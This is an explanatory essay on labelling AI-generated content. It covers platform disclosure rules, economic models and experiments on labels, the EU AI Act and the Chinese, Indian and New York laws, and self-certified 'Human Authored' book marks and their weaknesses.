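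Fraud of this kind usually means using automated plays to collect royalties. Bots play a track whether or not it has an AI label, so the label's stigma doesn't deter these uploaders, and only detection can stop them. The label hurts an honest musician more than YouTube's does because labeled tracks are also excluded from recommendations. The figures cover only tracks made entirely by AI, so they leave out songs with real vocals over an AI backing track.

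Meta has recently moved towards a mixture of these methods. In spring 2026, it required creators to label realistic video and sound but not images. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta extended the requirement to realistic images on 2 December. When Meta detects an unlabelled post that needs a label, it limits the post's reach and notifies the creator. The creator can disclose the AI use or ask for a review, and either step may restore the post to recommendations. Meta will no longer recommend repeat offenders' accounts to new followers. Obvious fantasy and minimal edits remain exempt.

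Instagram accounts built around an invented AI person must now also carry an "AI-generated profile" label or lose reach, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*. The "AI creator" label that Instagram introduced in May was worded more gently and did not affect reach. Harrison Dupré doubts that Meta will enforce the new rules well, since its platforms are already full of unlabelled AI content.

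### When required disclosure pays for a platform

Platforms earn money from AI content as well as human work, so it is not obvious why they should want labels. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) compares a platform that only runs a detector with one that also requires creators to disclose.

In the model, each creator makes one item. An item made by hand costs c to produce and is worth 1 to viewers. An item made with AI costs δc, where δ is between 0 and 1, and is worth v, which may be more or less than 1. If viewers see an AI label, they value the item at a fraction f of v. This fraction differs between creators, from near 0 for those whose audience dislikes AI to near 1 for those whose audience hardly minds. The detector is right with probability β, and the platform keeps a share r of the revenue.

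When the platform requires disclosure, a creator has three choices, with these expected earnings:

- Work by hand: (1 − r) − c
- Use AI and disclose it: (1 − r)fv − δc
- Use AI and conceal it: (1 − r)[β(fkv − p) + (1 − β)v] − δc

When a creator conceals AI use, there is a probability 1 − β that the detector misses it and viewers give the item its full value v. If the detector catches it, viewers apply the usual discount f and a further discount k for the concealment, and the platform imposes a penalty p. Creators with a low f therefore work by hand, and those with a high f disclose. If the penalty is small enough, some creators with an intermediate f may conceal.

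Without the disclosure rule, the detector still adds labels, but creators who don't disclose AI use lose nothing extra. The expected payoff for a creator who uses AI is then (1 − r)[βfv + (1 − β)v] − δc.

The platform and its creators disagree about using AI because the platform gets a share of the revenue but none of the savings. A creator will use AI to make something viewers like less than handmade work if it is cheap enough to make. This reduces the platform's revenue. A disclosure rule with a penalty drives some of these creators back to working by hand.

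Wu and colleagues draw their charts with r = 0.3, c = 0.5, β = 0.6 and k = 0.8. The table applies their formulas to these values and assumes that AI halves the cost of production (δ = 0.5). The platform sets the penalty that earns it the most. Total engagement would be 1 if everyone worked by hand.

| Quality of AI items (v) | Detector only: creators using AI | Detector only: engagement | Disclosure rule: by hand / conceal / disclose | Disclosure rule: engagement |
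|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 60% | 0.89 | 64% / 0% / 36% | 0.94 |
| 1.5 | 95% | 1.07 | 32% / 21% / 47% | 1.05 |
| 2.0 | 100% | 1.40 | 0% / 77% / 23% | 1.31 |

When AI matches human quality, the rule raises engagement but lowers creators' total earnings after costs by about 11%. A small penalty (0.11) is enough to stop all concealment. When AI is twice as good, the platform does best with no penalty, and most creators conceal their AI use. The rule still reduces unlabelled AI items from 40% of the total to 31%, but it lowers the platform's income, so the platform would not adopt it.

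With these numbers, requiring disclosure is beneficial when AI quality is between about 0.64 and 1.36. Below that range, nobody uses AI, so the rule makes no difference. Above it, AI items are worth so much that labelling them, or discouraging people from making them, wastes some of that value.

The rule also benefits the platform only within a range of cost savings. If AI quality is 1.2, that range is from about 28% to 91% of the cost of working by hand. With smaller savings, creators use AI mainly where their viewers gain from it, so the platform has no reason to discourage them. With larger savings, most creators keep using AI despite the label, and the label only lowers viewers' opinion of the result. The "middling" quality and savings that Wu and colleagues describe can therefore cover quite a wide range.

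The formulas also show a weakness in YouTube's automatic labels. A creator who fails to disclose for the first time and is detected gets the same label as one who disclosed, and viewers probably can't tell the two apart because YouTube uses a single format. This amounts to setting k = 1 and p = 0. Concealing then earns more than disclosing for every creator with f below 1, because the worst outcome is the label they would have received by disclosing. Only the penalties for repeated silence discourage this. Meta's new rule deters concealment a little more, because a detected creator loses reach until the dispute is settled. That could be a substantial loss for a post that gets most of its views on the first day.

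Wu and colleagues predict that platforms will relax their penalties as AI improves, from strict deterrence to none. But YouTube and Meta both tightened enforcement in 2026, even though AI tools had improved a great deal. This may be because viewers value much AI content less than its technical quality suggests, which would keep v low. Platforms may also be responding to new laws and bad publicity, which the model leaves out.

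Another of its results is that once AI content is valuable enough, a more accurate detector reduces the platform's profit, because the platform then labels more of the content that viewers would have enjoyed. A platform in that position has little reason to improve its detector voluntarily.

Two assumptions limit the model. The first is that the platform corrects every false label after a free appeal, so creators who work by hand never suffer from one. This does not match the experience of the photographers on Instagram. The second is that viewers take every unlabelled item at face value, however common AI becomes, whereas buyers in the first section's model grow suspicious of unlabelled items as AI use spreads.

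### Trust in images without a label

If viewers learn that a platform labels AI images, they may conclude that an image without a label is real. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested this in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (ICWSM 2026). In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts in random order and asked whether the event in each picture had really happened. Six pictures were news photographs, and six were AI fakes from fact-checkers' files, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring.

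A third of the participants saw no labels. The others saw a label on three of the six fakes, chosen at random. The label was "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. The researchers put the answers on a scale from 0 (definitely not authentic) to 1 (definitely authentic).

| Type of picture | Change in perceived authenticity |
|---|---|
| Fake labelled "AI-generated" | −0.091 |
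| Fake labelled "Misleading" | −0.093 |
| All pictures without a label, for people who saw labels elsewhere | +0.019 |
| News photographs only | +0.024 |
| Unlabelled fakes only | +0.011 (not significant) |

Labels made people believe unlabelled pictures more, but the increase was only about a fifth as large as the drop in belief in labelled ones. Belief seems to have risen more for real photographs than for unlabelled fakes, which would make most of this side effect welcome. However, the difference was not statistically significant, and Pawelczyk and colleagues say the study was too small to settle the question.

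They suggest weighing the benefit of labels against this harm, and their figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose a platform labels a share x of its AI fakes. Belief in those falls by 0.091, and belief in the rest rises by 0.019 at most. Average belief in fakes then falls if 0.091x is greater than 0.019(1 − x), which is true when x is above about 17%. With the smaller gain measured for unlabelled fakes, 0.011, the threshold is about 11%. It may be lower still, because half the fakes in the experiment had labels, and people who rarely see a label would probably draw weaker conclusions from its absence. Labels from a detector as weak as the one in the model by Wu and colleagues would therefore lower average belief in fakes.

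The average doesn't show which fakes go unlabelled, though. People who want to deceive will remove markers and avoid disclosure, so the unlabelled fakes may be the most harmful ones. The public's trust in labelling also makes these fakes more believable.

The labels "AI-generated" and "Misleading" had nearly the same effect, although the first describes a process and the second is an accusation. Participants seem to have treated both as a general warning. This did no harm in the experiment because the pictures were fakes, but the same reaction would be unfair to a museum that used AI to illustrate a real medieval battle. "AI-generated" may not have fit all the fakes either, since one was an altered photograph of the activist Greta Thunberg that may have involved ordinary editing and no AI.

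The participants were young (31 on average) and good with the internet, and they were asked to think about whether each event was real, which people scrolling through a feed may not do. An earlier American experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, run in December 2023, found that the label "AI-generated" reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations, about half the 0.27 in the German study. The label may have become a stronger warning between the two studies, but they also differed in country and design, and only the German one mixed real photographs with the fakes.

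### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Platforms can soften their own labeling rules when creators complain, but not the requirements in the European Union's AI Act. Article 50 of the Act divides responsibility for labeling between the companies that supply AI systems and those who use them.

Suppliers of systems that generate sound, images, video or text must mark the output in a form that software can read, but the mark need not be visible to people. The duty does not apply to tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially change what the user put in. Removing dust from a photo would probably fall under this exception, which Meta's first label lacked. Chatbot suppliers must also make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious.

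Since August 2026, the Act has required users, whom it calls "deployers", to disclose certain content. The term excludes people acting privately, so a joke picture in a family chat needs no label. A business, public body or professional creator must disclose deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, sound or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. They must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The notice must be clear and appear by the time someone first sees the content.

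Text needs no disclosure if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper can therefore have ChatGPT draft an article about a tax reform, let an editor check it and publish it without disclosing the AI use. Readers' reactions to a label in the experiment by Wang and colleagues give most publishers a reason to use this exception. One argument for the exception is that an editor who is responsible for an article has something to lose if it is wrong. But the rule does not specify how thorough the review must be, and readers cannot see whether it took place. To check, an inspector would have to ask for the publisher's records, as an organic certifier does on a farm.

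The exception for art is narrower. If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, the maker must still disclose the deepfake, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. For example, a film can mention a synthetic actor in its credits instead of labeling each scene.

The Act does not require a visible label on AI-written stories and poems, because they do not inform the public on matters of public interest. Experiments found the most consistent penalty for this kind of writing. A novelist who hides AI help does not violate Article 50, although a publisher's contract may require disclosure.

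Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, as Pawelczyk and colleagues note. AI-generated sound and pictures should become easier to trace if suppliers mark their output reliably. Text is harder to trace because an author can remove any mark by retyping or rephrasing it.

### China, India and New York

China's rules, which took effect in September 2025, cover more than Europe's. They apply to text, images, sound and video, and require both a label that people can perceive and a hidden one in the file's metadata. India amended its rules for internet companies in February 2026, and New York's law on advertisements came into force in June 2026. These laws differ most in whom they make responsible.

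| Place | Who must label | What breaking the rule can cost | What can go without a visible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Professional users, for deepfakes and public-interest text | Up to €15 million or 3% of annual revenue | Text with editorial review; written fiction; private use |
| China | AI services, platforms and the people who publish | Penalties under existing internet laws | Files that a service supplies unlabelled at a user's request |
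| India | AI tools and platforms; users of large platforms must declare | Loss of the platform's legal protection for users' posts | Text; routine editing |
| New York | Advertisers who use a synthetic performer | $1,000 the first time, then $5,000 | Sound-only advertisements; some advertisements for films and games |

In China an AI service may give users a file without a visible label if they ask for one and accept responsibility for labelling it when they publish it. This lets a designer put the label in a better place, but it also lets a dishonest user leave it off. The service must keep a record of the request for at least six months. Leaving off the label is therefore riskier than it would be elsewhere, because the authorities can trace the file to the person who asked for it. Platforms must also check the metadata of what people post and label content that they only suspect is AI-generated.

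According to Pawelczyk and colleagues, China also has penalties for labelling human work as AI-generated. India's rules instead encourage platforms to label too much. A large platform there must ask users whether a realistic image, video or recording is synthetic and use technical means to check the answer. If it knowingly lets unlabelled content through, it can lose its usual protection from lawsuits over what its users post. It risks far less by wrongly labelling a real photograph. A cautious platform will therefore add a label when in doubt, which is how Meta offended the photographers in 2024.

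New York's law is the narrowest. It requires advertisers to disclose conspicuously any synthetic performer they know is in an advertisement. A synthetic performer is a computer-made figure that looks like a human performer but is not recognisable as any real one. Sound-only advertisements are exempt, as are those that use AI only to translate a real performer's words. Advertisements for a film or game are also exempt if the synthetic performer appears in the same way in the work itself.

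The fines are unlikely to persuade an advertiser who expects a label to hurt sales. If a campaign brings in $200,000 and the label would reduce that by 5%, the advertiser would lose $10,000 in sales by including it. Leaving it off costs $1,000 for a first violation, even if the state is certain to notice. A well-known brand may still comply to protect its reputation, but a small seller can decide to pay the fine, or avoid the requirement by using a cartoon character.

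## "Human-made" marks

Most of the new labelling laws don't cover novels, so some authors who write without AI have begun to label their own books. Their marks are absence labels, like the Non-GMO Project's, but most book schemes take the author's word without testing it.

### Three schemes for books

The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, launched its "Human Authored" mark for members in January 2025. In March 2026 it opened the mark to anyone whose books are published in the United States. By then more than 3,000 authors had registered 5,000 titles, according to Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Opens Human Authored Certification to All U.S. Authors and Publishers* (2026). Members register titles for free, while others pay $10 a title and prove their identity through an outside service. Each author signs a licence agreement declaring that a person wrote the text, and can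 then print the mark on the cover. Every title gets a number in a public database. Authors need special permission to register more than ten titles a year.

The Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ* allows only a trivial amount of AI writing in a book's text. A spell-checker that corrects single words is acceptable, but a tool that rewrites whole sentences makes the book ineligible for the mark. Authors may use AI to find a title or build an index, but may not put the mark on AI-generated cover art.

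The Authors Guild's rule on using AI to plan a book seems to have become stricter within months. When the Guild announced the expansion, using AI for brainstorming or outlining did not disqualify a book. The FAQ allows such help only "at a very high level", and it describes using AI to develop characters and plot as contrary to the spirit of the mark, even if the book contains no AI-written sentences. The FAQ is probably later than the announcement, because it calls the trademark registered rather than pending.

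The Society of Authors in Britain started a sister scheme for its members in March 2026. Dillon (2026) reports in *Human Authored* that six months later more than 1,400 authors had joined and registered over 2,000 books. The Writers' Union of Canada followed in November. Its members make a legal declaration about books they wrote alone and published in or after 2020, but the union will not advise them on whether a particular book qualifies. The union's *Frequently Asked Questions* permits any use of AI that does not generate text, including outlining, so a novel plotted with a chatbot could qualify under the union's rules but not under the Guild's. The schemes share the name "Human Authored", and the Guild redesigned its logo for international use. Before 2002, organic certifiers likewise each had their own standard.

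Books By People, a British start-up, works with publishers instead of authors. A publisher fills in a questionnaire about its AI policies, joins as a member and submits titles. The company then reviews each book's "creation accounts, manuscript history, and signature analysis", according to its *Defending Organic Literature in an AI World*. Creation accounts describe how the author wrote the book, and manuscript history is the record of its successive versions. Signature analysis appears to mean that software looks for signs of who or what wrote the text and people then check the results.

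| | Authors Guild | Writers' Union of Canada | Books By People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Authors of books published in the US | Members, for books they wrote alone since 2020 | Publishers |
| AI help allowed | Word-level corrections, research, very general outlining | Anything that does not generate text | Some assistance, such as spelling and grammar checks |
| What the scheme checks | The author's identity | Membership | Drafts, accounts of the writing, the text |
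| Size | 5,000 titles (March 2026) | Nearly 100 authors by the morning after launch | Five publishers; first marked books due by the end of 2026 |

Books By People applied for its trademark in November 2025, and the Intellectual Property Office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/028* (2026) published the application in July 2026. The British government has since registered the mark and approved the rules for its use. The company checks the books itself; government officials do not, as Taiwan's Central News Agency (2026) points out. The publishers who want the mark are also the company's members, so it depends on them much as organic certifiers depend on the businesses they inspect.

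### Other arts and brand promises

VerifiedHuman, which compares itself to Fair Trade coffee, extends the idea beyond books, with separate standards for writers, visual artists, musicians and voice actors. Separate standards make sense because artists use AI differently in each field. For example, a singer may perform every note over an AI-generated backing track, which has no close equivalent in a novel.

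Some companies make the promise without a certifier. *Dream machine* (2026), a paper on the creative economy, gives three examples. Dove has committed never to use AI to represent real bodies, Lego emphasises human creativity in its campaigns, and Polaroid sells its cameras as an antidote to digital perfection. The paper calls "human-made" a luxury label and compares it with "hand-made" after industrialisation.

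Dove's promise is the most useful of the three because it is specific. Dove could use AI to plan a campaign or write a slogan without breaking the promise, but a critic who found an AI-generated woman in a Dove advertisement would know it had been broken. An emphasis on human creativity commits a company to very little. Promises from large brands are probably more reliable than an individual's, because the brands have more to lose than an unknown author, and photographers, models and agency staff would know if a claim were false. However, nobody audits these promises.

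### What the maker's word is worth

The Guild does not check manuscripts, because it knows of no reliable test for AI text. Its chief executive, Mary Rasenberger, argues that self-certification still works. Authors already promise in their contracts that a book is original, and publishers rely on that promise without verifying it.

A false "human-made" mark is much harder to expose than plagiarism. Any reader who knows both a plagiarised novel and its original can prove the copying, but a novel drafted by a chatbot has no original to find.

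The Guild relies on large penalties to make up for this. An author who registers an AI-written book breaks the licence, infringes the trademark and may commit consumer fraud. In a reply that the publishing journalist Friedman printed in *My Concerns About the Authors Guild Human Authored Certification*, Rasenberger puts the possible liability at hundreds of thousands of dollars. If a mark brings in an extra $1,000 of sales and a proven lie costs the author $200,000, lying loses money on average once the chance of having to pay exceeds 0.5%.

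The chance may be even smaller than that. Rasenberger says that a lawsuit costs at least six figures and that the Guild has no fund for litigation. At $10 a title, the Guild would need fees from 10,000 titles to pay for one $100,000 case, and its first 5,000 titles came from members, who pay nothing. Asking Amazon to remove a book costs far less, so a dishonest author is more likely to face removal than a lawsuit.

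The identity check, the fee and the limit of ten titles should deter people who upload hundreds of machine-written books. Friedman worries more about established authors who aren't entirely honest or who think their own use of AI is acceptable. A threat of damages does little to deter someone who doesn't believe they are lying. After talking to small presses that run manuscripts through a detector, she has a hunch that 25% to 50% of their books contain some AI-generated or AI-assisted text, especially in nonfiction.

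Readers can conclude less from a mark when more ineligible authors use it. In this invented example, 40 of every 100 new books contain too much AI text to qualify, and half of the other 60 carry the mark.

| Ineligible authors who take the mark anyway | Marked books that deserve it | Unmarked books with too much AI text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 57% |
| One in 20 | 94% | 56% |
| One in four | 75% | 50% |

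Without any mark, a reader who assumed that a book qualified would be right 60% of the time. If one ineligible author in four takes the mark, the same assumption about a marked book would be right only 75% of the time. Marks could also leave some readers worse off. In *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, Ziv (2026) warns of false confidence in content marked as genuine, and a reader who trusted the mark completely would be wrong about a quarter of marked books.

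No one seems to have been publicly penalised yet for misusing a human-made mark. The schemes are young, and the Guild has few ways to find misuse, so the lack of cases is weak evidence of how many authors are honest.

The nearest case is Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl*, which the publisher Hachette withdrew in spring 2026 over suspected AI use, though no false claim had been proven. Ballard denies having used AI herself (Waring, 2026, *Should we label books as written by humans?*). Copyright may have mattered as much as honesty, because American law protects only work with a human author. A researcher writing in the University of Liverpool's *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* (2026) thinks doubts about copyright could have been a big part of Hachette's decision. Friedman says that authors don't lose copyright just because they had help from AI, but publishers may still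 avoid the risk.

### Drafts, recordings and detectors

Authors can support a claim that their work is human-made with records of how they worked. John Degen, who helped launch the Canadian scheme, has years of drafts and editing records for a crime novel registered under the British one. In *What "Human Authored" Means… to Humans*, Degen (2026) nevertheless describes the mark as a promise to readers, not proof.

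Drafts are good evidence if they are hard to fake. A chatbot can produce a rough early version of a finished chapter in seconds, so a folder of drafts on the author's own computer proves less than it once did. Copies that somebody else received at the time, such as chapters emailed to an editor over two years, are stronger evidence. Books By People may benefit because publishers are likely to have such copies.

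In a comment on Friedman's article, the developer of a tool called WritersLogic makes the same objection to drafts. The tool records patterns throughout the writing process and stores a coded fingerprint of the text instead of the text itself. This would make it harder to invent a history afterwards. But a log or a video of someone typing cannot show whether they are composing or copying from a chatbot on another screen. A film of a painter at work is stronger evidence, because the brushwork is what is being certified. C2PA metadata can provide similar evidence for photographs.

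Verify My Writing, a rival to the Guild's scheme, bases its mark on the finished text. It uses the detector Pangram to score a manuscript from 0 to 100 and sells a "certified human written" seal to authors whose manuscripts score at least 95. Its founder told Friedman that writers buy the seal out of pride and to stand out in the market.

An honest writer can fail such a test. At the 0.22% false-alarm rate of the cancer association's detector, a test would reject about 11 of 5,000 honestly written books. That is a small number for a certifier but a serious matter for the 11 writers. The rate for novels could be quite different. Failing to detect AI text may be a more common error, as it was with medical papers.

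Suspicion can also do harm without any scheme. Degen describes people running prize-winning writing through detectors and publicly accusing the author if the result is not completely clean, and says that many of the targets have been emerging authors of colour. Friedman says that accusing a writer of using AI is already a common insult on social media, and she expects some authors to use it against others they dislike. Photographers face the same problem when viewers mistake real pictures for AI ones. A mark backed only by the author's word does little to protect an author from an accuser who already thinks the author is lying.

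### Whether a mark raises value

In the survey behind *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI work. Surveys about GM food produced similar answers, but shoppers then behaved differently. Friedman has found no study showing that certified books sell for more.

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) measured how much people would pay to play computer games designed by humans or by AI. Participants designed games by sending three rounds of messages to an AI coding agent. An AI model also designed games by sending one message to the same agent, with no human help. Other participants tried a game and stated the most they would pay to play it for at least a minute instead of a plain version. The payment rule made it in their interest to answer truthfully. Some were told who had designed each game, and others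 were not.

If people value a human designer for its own sake, knowing who designed each game should have made them pay relatively more for the human games. In the two studies with consumers, people who did not know the designer paid an average of 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for the human ones, and people who did know paid 6.0 cents more. The difference between these premiums was not statistically significant (p = 0.79). Participants had noticed the information, since they later remembered the designer correctly for 92.8% of games.

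People who were not told who designed the games could not tell AI games from human ones. They gave AI games a 59.3% chance of having a human designer and human games a 58.2% chance. Because people were this unsure that a human had designed the human games, a "human-made" label could have helped, but it didn't.

The result is weaker evidence about human-made marks than it first seems. Consumers were told that the human designers had "worked with an AI", so every game involved AI and the labels differed only in whether a person had directed it. In the writing experiments by Raj and colleagues, readers marked down a story written with AI as a tool as much as one written by AI alone. If players felt the same way, neither label would have had the appeal that a game made without AI might have. The result also may not apply to novels, which are very different from casual games.

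The experiment with power banks and perfumes tested a cleaner label by showing some participants a picture marked "human-generated". The mark had no significant effect on authenticity or the two other reactions the researchers measured, Pipeline Mag reports. People may have assumed that a photographer took any unmarked product photograph, so they would have learned nothing new from the mark. In the first section's model, an absence label has little value when buyers hardly suspect AI or hardly mind it, and both may be true of a power bank.

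*Beauty Is Human* (2026) suggests another reason a mark might add little. People who love an AI-generated artwork tend to think a human made it. If so, a good unmarked novel already gets much of the credit a mark would bring, and the mark would help most with work that readers find doubtful. The paper also notes that studies comparing AI labels with human ones do not show what people believe when there is no label. Those studies can therefore find a large gap between the two labels even when a human-made mark adds nothing to unmarked work.

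Kerim, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Transparency*, compared "human made", "AI assisted" and "AI generated" labels on image and video advertisements, using eye tracking, facial expressions, skin responses and questions. The more automation a label implied, the more it reduced perceived authenticity and opinions of the advertisement and brand. The effect was stronger when people saw the label before the advertisement. Labels also drew people's eyes early and took attention away from the persuasive content, so even a "human made" label may weaken an advertisement by distracting viewers from the product.

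The order of the three labels seems to conflict with the finding that "AI as a tool" was no better than "AI". People may react differently to labels on advertisements and on stories, or they may take "assisted" to mean a smaller AI contribution than "using an AI model". Either way, an advertiser who used some AI would gain by understating how much they used.

None of these experiments rules out a market for the marks. The Non-GMO label worked because a minority of shoppers looked for it, and an average over all participants can hide such a group. Friedman's copyeditor, who reads a lot of fiction on Kindle Unlimited, told her she would value a sign that a book was entirely human-authored, as long as it meant more than "passed the captcha". Readers like her want the check that the Guild does not provide.

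### Rewarding honest authors or deepening the stigma

Supporters say that a "human-made" mark lets authors who avoid AI stand out without requiring anyone else to disclose AI use. Authors who use AI can leave the mark off without lying. That is an advantage over a presence label, which penalizes authors who honestly disclose AI use. According to Rasenberger, the Guild would still prefer AI-generated books to carry a label, but Congress has not required one. Amazon asks authors about AI use but does not publish their answers.

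Critics reply that the marks hurt honest authors who don't have one. One author quoted by Friedman asked whether shoppers would assume that all the unmarked books in a shop came from AI. In the invented example above, suspicion of an unmarked book rises from 40% to 57% if half of the eligible authors take the mark and nobody cheats. With a stigma of 20, as in the first section, an honest author without a mark loses about 11 per book instead of 8. If only one eligible author in 100 takes the mark, suspicion rises to 40.2%. So few books carry the marks now that they probably have very little effect on other books, though that would change if large publishers adopted them.

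Friedman also thinks that having to advertise one's humanity may be a sign of weakness, and that the mark will quickly lose whatever value it has. She sees it as playing on writers' anger and professional insecurity. Authors may be registering partly to join a cause, which would explain why they register without evidence that the mark increases sales. Dillon suggests this when she describes the British scheme as a signal to policymakers as well as readers.

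The spread of AI into ordinary software is the harder problem. Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books* notes that most spelling and grammar tools now seem to contain AI. The schemes allow corrections, so their marks mean that a person wrote the sentences, not that the book is free of AI. But the same program that fixes a comma will also offer to rewrite the paragraph. One of Friedman's readers asks how an author can remember, after years of work, whether a chatbot improved a sentence in the third draft or whether an early editor used one. Canada's rule depends on whether AI generated any of the text. This is easier to apply than the Guild's test of whether AI influenced the plot, but it excludes less of what readers might object to.

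Austrian publishers have decided that a general "AI-free" sticker is unworkable, according to *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026) by Entangled Text, a company that sells AI writing tools and has an interest in that conclusion. The publishers adopted a model contract that requires authors to disclose AI use to them. Authors can then send the publisher, who already has the drafts, a few sentences on what AI did, without showing readers a label. Belgian publishers are still considering their own mark.
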